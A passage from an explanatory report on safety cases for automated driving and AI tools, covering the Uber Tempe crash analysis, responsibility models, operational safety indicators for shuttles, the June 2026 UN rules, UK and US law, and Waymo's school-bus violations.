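| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
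| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual behaviour of that type of object, such as a vehicle following its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore appeared in the data as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the next lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

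Uber's trainers knew that jaywalkers were a hazard, but the company's software didn't reflect it. The trainers taught the people who sat in the cars to watch for jaywalkers and used motorised dummies for practice. Those employees told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding the collision required harder braking than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the most that Uber allowed its system to use. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in such an emergency the system held off braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez, while it checked the hazard and gave her a chance to take over. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber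 had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s), about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it needed to brake at 19.3² / (2 × 22), or about 8.5 m/s². Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

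The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's engineers had set to switch off whenever their system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, and was running both together. Since Uber was able to resolve the conflict within nine months, it would have struggled to justify leaving the Volvo system off in a safety case written before the crash.

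With these measures missing or weakened, the car depended on Vasquez. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

People are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and Uber had made this job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 employees through these reviews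 breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez.

Uber had no safety division and no plan that assigned responsibility for assessing risk. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. No regulator required a safety assessment. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited companies to submit self-assessments but didn't evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 companies had permits to test in California alone. Arizona required a short written statement, but only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside.

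The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, its failure to deal with drivers' complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Only Vasquez was convicted. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence is an "undesignated felony", which a court could later reduce to a misdemeanour (LAist).

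### The accident as a bow-tie

Engineers use *bow-tie analysis* in railways, civil aviation and other fields. They draw a *top event* in the middle, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. They put the *threats* that could cause it on the left and its possible *consequences* on the right, so the diagram looks like a bow-tie. They then draw *barriers* across the lines that connect these to the top event. Barriers on the left should prevent the top event, and those on the right should make its consequences less severe. Engineers can also add *escalation factors*, which make a barrier less effective.

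Ryan Conmy and colleagues chose this method because analysts can write beside each barrier who is responsible for it, which other common methods don't provide for. Their bow-tie of the Tempe collision has these parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Threat | A pedestrian crosses a major road |
| Barriers before the top event | Detecting and classifying the pedestrian; predicting her path; working out whether the car can avoid her; alerting the driver; braking or steering by the system; action by the driver |
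| Top event | The pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Barriers after the top event | Volvo's emergency braking; action by the driver; treatment by the emergency services |
| Consequence | Death or severe injury |

The driver appears on both sides because she could have acted as soon as Herzberg was visible or at the last moment. The escalation factors include the changing classifications, the suppressed warnings, the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to monitor her. Each barrier has a red, amber or green mark for its effectiveness.

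This is more informative than saying the driver wasn't looking. Most of the barriers were Uber's responsibility, and several were already weak when Vasquez picked up her phone. An engineer who had drawn the diagram in 2017 might have noticed how much depended on one person's attention.

The diagram names only three roles: Uber, the driver and the emergency services. It shows the pedestrian only as the threat and the second employee only as someone no longer in the car. Ryan Conmy and colleagues think Uber should have explicitly justified removing that employee.

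### Findings, roles and duties

To look for missing roles, Ryan Conmy and colleagues went through the NTSB's findings one by one. For each they noted the related role, any duties under guidance or law, whether the finding contributed to the death, and whether anyone faced legal liability for it. Their table has 17 rows. Five concern things that made no difference, such as the driver's licence and the emergency response. Herzberg's impairment is a possible contribution, and the other 11 findings are definite ones. Grouped by role, the 12 definite or possible contributions look like this:

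| Role | What contributed | Duties listed | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Inattention | To follow her training; potentially a legal duty | Case still open in 2023 |
| Uber | Too little monitoring of drivers; limited risk analysis; suppressed braking; disabled Volvo system; removal of the second employee; poor safety culture | General good practice in risk assessment and safety culture; no specific legal duty known | Untested because of the settlement |
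| Pedestrian | Crossing away from a crosswalk; possibly impairment | Arizona traffic law | None |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Lack of federal oversight; lack of state oversight; lack of rules for automated vehicles | None available | None |

Six of the 11 definite contributions concern Uber and three concern regulators or lawmakers. These counts do not measure each party's share of responsibility for the death, because the number of findings depends on how the NTSB divided its report, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues do not judge how large each contribution was.

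Arizona had rules about pedestrians who cross between junctions and drivers who watch screens, but the table lists no specific legal duty for any of Uber's six contributions. Uber may still have had some, because the table covers only the duties that appeared in the NTSB's report or in legal proceedings at the time. But the table does suggest that the specific rules applied mainly to the pedestrian and the driver, while Uber had discretion over the decisions that made their encounter so dangerous.

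The table includes regulators, lawmakers and the pressure that Uber's directors put on their staff, all of which the bow-tie omits. Ryan and colleagues cite an analysis by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, who found that people at Uber's unit feared for the unit's survival and that the company discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. An engineer in that position might rush a risk assessment even if she knew how to do a good one.

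These omissions all occur because analysts normally draw only barriers that exist. A safety assessment would have appeared in the bow-tie as a barrier if a regulator had required one, but no regulator did. A manufacturer's engineers may also think that gaps in regulation are outside their job, since they don't write the regulations.

The bow-tie also doesn't show how people in one role pass risk on to people in another. Uber designed the training Vasquez was supposed to follow and was responsible for checking that she followed it. When the company neglected these checks, she became more likely to fail at her own task.

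The comparison is somewhat unfair to bow-ties. Ryan Conmy and colleagues built theirs from the technical safety measures in the NTSB's report, so they understandably left out managers and regulators. Another analyst could have added pressure from directors as an escalation factor. The exercise shows what engineers are likely to omit if they follow their usual practice, and they could correct that while still using bow-ties.

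### An argument about roles

Ryan Conmy and colleagues responded with a fragment of a safety case, written in GSN, that makes roles part of the argument. Its top claim, G1, is that the developers have identified all the roles associated with the causes of a risk, where possible, and reduced each role's contribution until it is acceptably safe. Three claims support it:

- **G1.1:** The developers have identified the roles associated with the causes of each risk, where possible.
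- **G1.2:** They have determined how each role contributes to each risk.
- **G1.3:** They manage each contribution so that it is acceptably safe.

For G1.1 in the campus shuttle example, the developers need an analysis that connects causes with people as well as with components. They could take each assumption in the argument and ask who could make it false. Assumption 2 is that pedestrians are in view from at least 15 metres away. A delivery driver who parks beside the route can make that false, as can the hospital manager who decides where deliveries go, but an analysis of the shuttle's parts would include neither of them.

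The words "where possible" are necessary because some causes, such as a sudden fog bank, may not involve anyone's role, and because nobody can trace every small decision in a large organisation. But a careless team could use the same words to excuse a short list, so the developers must also justify the depth of their analysis.

For G1.2, the developers must consider each role against each risk. With 15 roles and 20 risks that makes 300 combinations, most of which they could probably dismiss in a sentence. But people in different roles depend on one another, so considering each role separately isn't enough. The remote operator can compensate for a dirty camera only if the depot technician has told her about it. Examining every pair of roles for each risk would add 2,100 combinations, so the developers would need a way to find the few that matter.

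Ryan Conmy and colleagues left that way of finding them unfinished. They call it a "role transparent causal safety analysis" and describe it as the next stage of their research. Without it, the developers have no agreed method for supporting their claim.

To support G1.3, the developers have to show which measures they chose for each contribution and justify rejecting the others. For the parked vans, they might choose bollards and explain why they didn't move the whole route. They also need current evidence that people are performing their duties, for example that somebody is monitoring a safety driver.

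Ryan Conmy and colleagues add a claim that any risk one role imposes on another is acceptably safe. At Tempe, this would have required Uber to examine how removing the second employee affected the one who stayed. She risked losing her job or being prosecuted, as well as physical harm. However, the fragment covers only safety risks, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues leave wider ethical questions to arguments such as PRAISE. They also haven't yet settled who should be responsible for each part of the safety case.

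### Planned and analysed models

In their later paper, Ryan and colleagues propose a type of diagram called a *responsibility model*, which could supply some of the missing analysis. They adapted it from diagrams researchers had used for physical tasks, such as dealing with a fire. Its basic statement is that an *actor* is responsible, in a particular sense, for an *occurrence*.

An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The diagrams also contain *resources*, which are things that people or systems produce or use, such as a warning, a safety policy or a database. Resources are useful because they can link people who never deal with each other. For example, a database may be the only connection between a nurse who enters a blood test result and an engineer who trains a model on it ten years later. Other lines in the diagrams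 show who uses a resource and who is subordinate to whom.

The analysts begin with a *planned model*, which shows how everyone's tasks are supposed to work. For the shuttles, it might show the depot technician checking the cameras each morning and the detector using the images.

The analysts then make one or more *analysed models* by attaching guidewords to the tasks and resources, much as engineers do for components in the York method. If the check is "late", the shuttles leave the depot with dirty lenses. If it is "insufficient", the technician checks ten shuttles and skips two. A "missing" warning from a detector may have different consequences from a "late" one, so the analysts draw another model.

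When something goes wrong in an analysed model, the sense of responsibility on the line can change. An AI system that had a task can become merely a cause of the outcome, because nobody can appropriately ask it to justify itself. A person who had a task may become answerable or legally liable. For example, the technician might have to explain why she skipped two shuttles. If she answers that half an hour isn't long enough for 12 shuttles, the manager who set the hours is the next person to question. If she did her job properly and the camera failed for another reason, her responsibility doesn't change.

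Ryan and colleagues first demonstrated the method on the Uber crash in Tempe. In the planned model, NHTSA oversees testing, although its safety assessment is voluntary. Uber develops the driving system, analyses the risks, trains the driver and monitors her attention. It also has a moral obligation to maintain a just safety culture. The driving system warns of collisions, and the driver and other road users watch for them.

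In the analysed model, Uber's risk assessment is "insufficient", so it doesn't produce adequate safety requirements for the driving system. The system's warning is then "late", and the driver's monitoring is "insufficient". The diagram helps show how earlier failures left more of the risk with the driver. It also includes her criminal liability for endangerment but no corresponding liability for Uber.

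But because the NTSB didn't name individuals, the model lists "Uber" as answerable for the risk assessment and can't show which manager should have improved it. A company that drew the model in advance could name the responsible staff. At Uber, this might have revealed that nobody had the job of regularly reviewing the camera recordings.

### The diabetes predictor

Ryan and colleagues' other example is the tool that predicts complications of type 2 diabetes. It was still in development when they looked for ways it could harm patients because of how people had divided the work.

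During a consultation, the tool processes the patient's recent test results and reports a "high" or "low" risk of a particular complication within the next six months. It doesn't recommend treatment, and the doctor is free to ignore it, but it can still influence her decision. If it wrongly reports a low risk, the patient may go without treatment, and a wrong report of high risk may lead to treatment the patient doesn't need.

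The planned model covers both development and use. The developer trains the tool on patient records maintained by staff at many clinics. The British medicines regulator, MHRA, approves the developer's safety assessment, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) provides the clinical guidelines that help define high and low risk. In use, the doctor has a duty of care and combines the tool's prediction with other records and what the patient tells her.

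The analysts then added the label "part of" to the clinics' task of maintaining records, meaning that the clinics do only part of it. Among the records that stated how deprived patients were, those from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by about 20 to 1. The more deprived group also had more missing values (15% against 5%).

These proportions make the problem easy to miss. Suppose the tool is correct for 90% of less deprived patients and 70% of more deprived ones (both accuracy figures are invented). With 20 times as many patients in the first group, its overall accuracy would be about 89%, and a developer who saw only that figure would have little reason to worry.

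In the model, the incomplete records produce a biased training database, which can lead to "insufficient" training of the tool. The tool may then give the "opposite" of the correct prediction, and the doctor may choose an "incorrect" treatment. Nobody in the planned model had the task of dealing with this bias.

Ryan and colleagues therefore added a task, "compensation for bias", and assigned it to the developer. The developer can use *imputation*, a set of methods for estimating missing values from the available data. If some bias remains, the developer is answerable for it, but can justify it by showing that further reduction wasn't practicable and by telling the tool's users about it.

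This is useful because someone is responsible for the new task before anyone has been hurt. But imputation can't fully replace data from missing patients. If people missed their blood tests because they were too ill to travel, estimates based on healthier patients would be wrong for those patients, whose cases matter most. The model shows that someone is responsible for reducing the bias, but testing on more deprived patients is the only way to find out whether they succeeded.

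The rest of the risk stays with the doctor. If she follows a wrong prediction, she is answerable for the treatment and may be liable, so she is still a potential liability sink. Ryan and colleagues argue that she can at least learn from the model that predictions are less reliable for more deprived patients, which gives her grounds for disagreeing with the tool.

That helps only if the information reaches her in the consulting room, since she is unlikely to read a responsibility model between appointments. The developer could make the tool display a warning when a patient's records are incomplete, or give no prediction when too much is missing. The developer could also publish the tool's accuracy for each group, so that a practice in a deprived area could decide whether to use it.

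### Weighing the method

The idea behind these models is sound, but the evidence that they work is thin. Ryan and colleagues report positive reactions from experts they spoke to. They haven't carried out a formal study with safety engineers in industry or tried the models on a real safety case, and they say both would be valuable.

Tempe is a weak test because everyone already knew what had gone wrong. An analyst who has read the NTSB's report will naturally write "insufficient" beside Uber's risk assessment. In 2017 the same analyst would have had to attach guidewords to dozens of tasks without knowing which mattered, possibly in a company that discouraged bad news. The diabetes example is better because nobody had been harmed, but it examined a data problem that was already known. A more convincing test would be to give engineers only the documents written before each of several accidents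 and see whether they could identify the right weaknesses with their models.

The models also do not measure how much each role contributed. A line from Uber to a late warning looks the same whether the company was the main cause or a minor one. Ryan and colleagues leave this for later work and note that philosophers and safety engineers disagree about how to compare causes. They also do not yet have firm criteria for deciding when someone is answerable for an outcome and when they merely helped cause it, so two analysts could draw different models of the same accident.

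A court dividing damages between a manufacturer and a supplier needs some idea of their shares, which the models don't provide. An engineer trying to prevent the next accident can often do without one. She doesn't need to know whether the missing second employee accounted for 10% or 40% of the Tempe collision to see that putting someone back in the seat would help. But if she has 50 weaknesses and time to deal with only ten, she needs the ordinary methods of estimating risk to rank them.

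Many companies already record responsibilities more simply, in a *RACI matrix*. Each cell of this table of tasks and roles shows whether someone is *responsible* for doing the task, *accountable* for its result, *consulted* about it or *informed* of it. For the shuttles' camera checks, the technician would be responsible, the depot manager accountable, the detector's supplier consulted, and the remote operator informed.

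Ryan and colleagues consider these matrices too coarse for AI systems, because project managers use them for broad tasks such as "prepare a safety case". A matrix doesn't show that the detector's miss rate depends on the camera checks, or what happens if the technician does them late. It also usually covers people working on the project, so it would probably omit the clinics whose records ended up in the diabetes tool.

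A filled cell in a matrix can also be misleading. In 2017, Uber could have accurately listed its head of operations as accountable for safety, but the entry wouldn't have shown that this person lacked experience in safety management and already had another job. A responsibility model could record this with the word "insufficient" if someone were willing to write it.

Matrices do have practical advantages, since people can read one without training, it fits on a page, and the usual convention is to name exactly one accountable person for each task. The published model of the Tempe crash is less precise, because in most of the important places it names "Uber" rather than a person. For the shuttles, the company could sensibly keep a matrix for routine tasks and draw responsibility models only for the assumptions whose failure could kill someone. Each task that a model adds, such as keeping delivery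 vans away from the route, would then go into the matrix with a person's name beside it.

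## Keeping the case valid during operation

After the shuttles' operating company has assigned each task to a named person, it still has to check whether the argument those tasks support remains true. The company justified the service using the evidence it had on opening day. Over the following years, the supplier will change the software, the hospital will change the campus, and some assumptions will turn out to have been wrong from the start.

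### Why a safety case expires

Suppose the supplier offers version 4.3 of the pedestrian detector. The brake tests still count, because the brakes haven't changed, but the 3,000 test encounters used version 4.2. The supplier can repeat those encounters with version 4.3 and also run it on recordings from the service. A pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle about 9,600 times a year, and a computer could replay them all overnight.

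Suppose version 4.2 missed ten of these people. Version 4.3 detects seven of the ten but misses four others whom the old version detected, so the number missed falls to seven. If the four are all children, the company should probably still refuse the update. Replaying recordings also can't test a change to how the shuttles brake or steer, because the people in a recording don't react to what the new software does.

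The effects of an update are harder to work out when one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan raised such "end-to-end" systems at a UN meeting in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Japan's paper mentions that it is difficult to see how these models reach decisions and to find the root cause of an accident. With no separate detector to retest, a company might have to repeat its tests of the whole vehicle after every update.

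The shuttles' surroundings can change while the software stays the same. Pedestrians may come to expect the shuttles to stop, and step out in front of one every 25 km instead of every 50. The shuttles would then hit people twice as often, even though the detector works as well as before.

An assumption can also be false from the beginning. If the test encounters never resembled those in service, the case is wrong even if nothing on the campus changes, and somebody can discover the error at any time.

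### Tying a claim to data

A *safety performance indicator* is a quantity measured during operation, with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The company can derive a threshold for the shuttles from its target of no more than one serious injury per 5 million km. Suppose tests in fog and at dusk showed that the laser scanner also misses one in 50 of the people the detector misses, rather than the one in 100 the engineers had hoped for. The detector may then miss no more than one pedestrian per 100,000 km, since 100,000 × 50 is 5 million. This is twice as strict as the original claim of one in 1,000 encounters.

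Over the first year's 480,000 km, the claim allows 4.8 misses on average. The logs show ten. If the detector really missed one person per 100,000 km, the probability of ten or more misses would be

1 − e^(−4.8) × (1 + 4.8 + 4.8²/2! + … + 4.8⁹/9!) ≈ 0.025

A result this bad would therefore occur in about one year in 40 even if the claim were true. The company can't rule out bad luck, but it shouldn't assume that bad luck is the explanation. At the observed rate, the shuttles would hit somebody every 2.4 million km, about twice as often as the target allows. They would still have an 82% chance of getting through the year without hitting anyone, so a company that counted only injuries would probably think nothing was wrong.

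The number of misses doesn't explain what went wrong. For that, the company needs to know how many pedestrians stepped out and who they were:

| What else the logs show | Likely explanation | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 encounters, with misses among all kinds of people (one in 960) | The detector is worse than claimed | The supplier |
| 19,200 encounters (one miss in 1,920) | The detector is about as good as claimed, but more people step out | The hospital, with better crossings, or the operating company, with lower speeds |
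| 9,600 encounters, of which 96 involved wheelchairs; six of the ten misses were among those 96 | The detector misses one wheelchair user in 16 but meets the claim for everyone else | The supplier, while the operating company keeps the shuttles away from the dialysis unit |

An annual count is slow, so the company might also set an alarm at three misses in one month. If the claim is true, this gives a false alarm about once in ten years. If misses suddenly become ten times as frequent, the alarm has a 76% chance of going off within a month. But if they only double, it takes 21 months on average, so the company needs both counts. It should also expect some false alarms overall, because 20 independent indicators, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in a year, have a 40% chance of producing at least one that year.

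The count of missed pedestrians may be too low. The shuttle's computer can record a miss only if something else, usually the laser scanner, detects the pedestrian. If fog blinds both sensors, the computer doesn't record the miss. Staff therefore also have to watch a random sample of the video.

Injuries and crashes are *lagging* indicators because they are recorded after harm has happened. Near misses occur earlier and more often, which makes them *leading* indicators. A leading indicator is useful only if it is connected with the harm, and researchers have begun to test this. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented results from recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch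 of normal driving about 88% of the time.

The result is promising, but the recordings come from an American study of human drivers. An automated car may crash even when it has kept a perfect distance, as Uber's car in Tempe did when it repeatedly reclassified a woman with a bicycle.

### Who decides, and how fast

An indicator does nothing for safety unless somebody has to act on it. The company should settle the responses before it opens the service, because a manager who first discusses them after a bad month will have reasons to find the number acceptable. For the shuttles, the plan might look like this:

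| Event | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A camera is dirty or has slipped | The depot technician keeps the shuttle in | Before it leaves |
| The detector stops reporting anyone | The remote operator stops the fleet | Within minutes |
| The scanner stops a shuttle for someone the detector missed | A safety engineer reviews the recording | Next working day |
| Three misses in a month, or ten in a year | The safety manager restricts the speed or route and calls in the supplier | Within a week |
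| A serious injury | A director stops the service; it restarts only after an independent assessor agrees | The same hour |
| A new software version | The manufacturer identifies the affected claims; the assessor accepts the new evidence | Before installation |

The deadlines depend on how quickly harm could accumulate. At one collision per 2.4 million km, the risk of a collision in a week of normal service is about 1 in 260, so the safety manager has some time to investigate. If the detector fails completely, the shuttles depend on the scanner alone to detect people who step out. Even if the scanner misses only one person in 50, the shuttles will hit somebody every 2,500 km, a distance the fleet covers in two days.

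The safety manager also needs enough independence to use this authority. If her bonus depends on punctual shuttles, she will probably spend the whole week looking for a harmless explanation. After ten misses, she can improve the detector, reduce the exposure or prove that another part of the system compensates. She can't return to the old limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters, because the company tightened it when the scanner turned out to be worse than expected.

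The company's safety management system should make such decisions routine. It sets out who receives the indicators, who trains the technicians and who checks whether last year's corrections worked. The first global rules for automated driving require every manufacturer to have such a system.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale, such as Japan and those of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined operating domain, even if a person must sometimes take over.

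Neither text consists mainly of pass-or-fail vehicle tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. The texts have four main requirements relevant to a safety case.

The manufacturer must present a safety case that shows, with claims, arguments and evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the case under UN Regulation No. 185, while an assessor designated by the country reviews it under GTR No. 26. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably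 foreseeable conditions.

**The safety management system.** Authorities audit the manufacturer's organisation as well as its vehicle. The manufacturer needs a safety policy in which it sets out its principles and objectives, acknowledges the risks of its work throughout the system's life, and describes who governs safety and how staff take part in a safety culture. It also needs training plans and channels for sharing information.

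After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor how they perform and report significant safety events to the authorities. Of all the requirements, this one most directly keeps the safety case up to date, because it provides new evidence after approval.

Vehicles must store data that lets investigators reconstruct what the automated system did. An older UN rule for automated lane-keeping already requires vehicles to record when the system took over and when it asked the driver to resume control. Without this record, investigators might be unable to prove whether the driver or the system was in control just before a crash.

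The text still has defects, and Britain submitted a long list of them in October 2026. For example, the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, and the text doesn't require a record when someone switches off the automated system remotely. Britain also found requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A manufacturer and an authority could therefore disagree in good faith about which events the manufacturer has to report.

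The gap is larger for services such as the shuttles. The duties fall on the manufacturer, but the operating company cleans the cameras, hires the remote operators and decides whether to run in sleet. The European Commission has proposed dividing design and operational responsibilities between the two. It also wants leading safety indicators, a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit link from monitoring findings to a review of the approval. That link would matter most, because a manufacturer can report 50 events on time and still leave a false claim in its safety case if nobody has to check the case against the reports.

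A new working group will consider these proposals. It will hold its first meeting in The Hague in December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

#### Updates and new approvals

An approval covers a particular version of a system, so regulators have to decide which updates need a new approval. If they require a full approval for every change, manufacturers will bundle their corrections and vehicles will drive for months with known faults. But vehicles on the road may soon have little in common with the approved version if updates never need a new approval.

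Under UN rules, manufacturers get an identification number for software that affects an approval, so an authority can tell which version a registered car is running. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer can apply for a new approval for cars already on the road, and authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible. The working group's task list includes thresholds for updates, so it is still discussing how large a change must be before it needs new scrutiny.

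In October 2026, the Netherlands presented an approach in which manufacturers would have an audited management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing and changes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this is meant to avoid the need to re-approve model updates. The idea is sensible for small corrections, but an auditor who approves a company's process hasn't seen how a particular version behaves around children. A compromise would be to let the company install an update without prior approval only if it tests the update by replaying a fixed set of recorded encounters and sends the authority the results for each group of people.

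#### What the guidance document adds

A separate guidance document explains how to apply both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it creates no new obligations but contains examples, advice on structuring a safety case, report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. It may still have considerable influence, because an authority that has never assessed a safety case will probably start with the examples.

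Under one proposed passage, manufacturers should explain how they have defined the competent and careful driver and how they allow for differences between countries. That leaves them a lot of freedom, but the authority can see the definition and object to it.

### When the rules take effect

Press reports in the summer, such as S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, described the rules as adopted. The forum did vote to adopt them, but the vote didn't bring either text into force.

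The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object, the regulation will be legally adopted and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, won't be bound on that date.

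No. 26 has no comparable date. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each country is expected to begin the process of putting all or part of such a regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Until a country acts, No. 26 imposes no duties on manufacturers there.

China has moved fastest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard for automated driving was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the draft of No. 26 and add more detailed provisions.

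The guidance will probably arrive last. The forum is due to discuss it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Authorities may therefore have to apply No. 185 for about two months with only draft guidance.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer than the UN texts about who is answerable. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. In van de Poel and Sand's terms, this is forward-looking responsibility. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a licensed operator also has duties.

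The government can order a company to correct a problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they are entitled to. Managers can be prosecuted as well as companies. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence, which gives it another reason to keep good records.

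The Act is largely untested in practice. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on secondary legislation.

The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The continuing duty comes from the general law on defects. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall and impose civil penalties. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits that it can suspend.

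NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 July 2026. The possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. The agency plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, and comments are open until 31 July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company will not break a federal rule by letting its safety case go out of date.

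Companies must report crashes. NHTSA (2026) has applied to renew this requirement for three years in a form it describes as streamlined and focused on safety-critical information. The IIHS researchers' independent check of Waymo's record depended on the written descriptions in these reports, and shorter descriptions would make such checks harder.

| Rules | Who has the continuing duty | What happens if it lapses | Position in November 2026 |
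|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer | The authority can withdraw its approval | Earliest entry into force about 30 January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The manufacturer, once a country adopts it | Depends on national law | A template with no direct legal force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised self-driving entity, and the operator if nobody in the vehicle is in charge | Orders, fines, suspension or withdrawal; prosecution for false or withheld information | Full system planned for late 2027 |
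| US federal law | The manufacturer, for defects | Recall and civil penalties | In force, but without a required safety case |

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August.

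Waymo updated its software, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which it said had received the correction by 17 November. But the district recorded further violations in December and January, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a car stopped for a bus that month, and its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

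No child was hurt in these incidents, so an indicator based on injuries would not have detected them. They are also compatible with Waymo's very good overall crash record. Waymo hasn't published the full safety case for these releases, so the following account of what a maintained case would have required is an inference.

The safety case would have contained a claim that the cars stop for school buses and remain stopped, with an indicator such as violations per 1,000 encounters. Waymo's logs could supply the counts of violations and encounters. After the Atlanta video, someone would have had to search the logs for similar events, and Waymo might have found the problem in Austin before the school district did.

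The case would also have set a standard for accepting the correction. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. At that rate, the cars had a 22% chance of going a week without a violation, so one such week after an update was weak evidence that the update had worked. Three in a row would have been much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening without any improvement was about 1%.

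In the meantime, Waymo could have stopped operating at the times when children were getting on and off school buses. The Austin district asked it to do this, and Waymo declined. It may have had good reasons, since human drivers would have made some of the journeys instead, and they also pass school buses. But a maintained case would have recorded those reasons and compared the lost journeys with the risk to the children. A restriction of a few hours on school days seems small enough that Waymo would have needed a strong argument against it.

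The incident with the remote assistant shows that the recall couldn't settle the matter, because correcting the software doesn't help if the car asks a person and the person gets it wrong. If Waymo's case relied on assistants to recognise a bus's signals, it needed evidence that they could do so on a video feed, under time pressure. The UN texts don't yet deal with this in detail. Britain has proposed common definitions for the different kinds of remote support, and possibly requirements for what the vehicle should do when expected support doesn't arrive, but support that gives a wrong answer needs the same attention.

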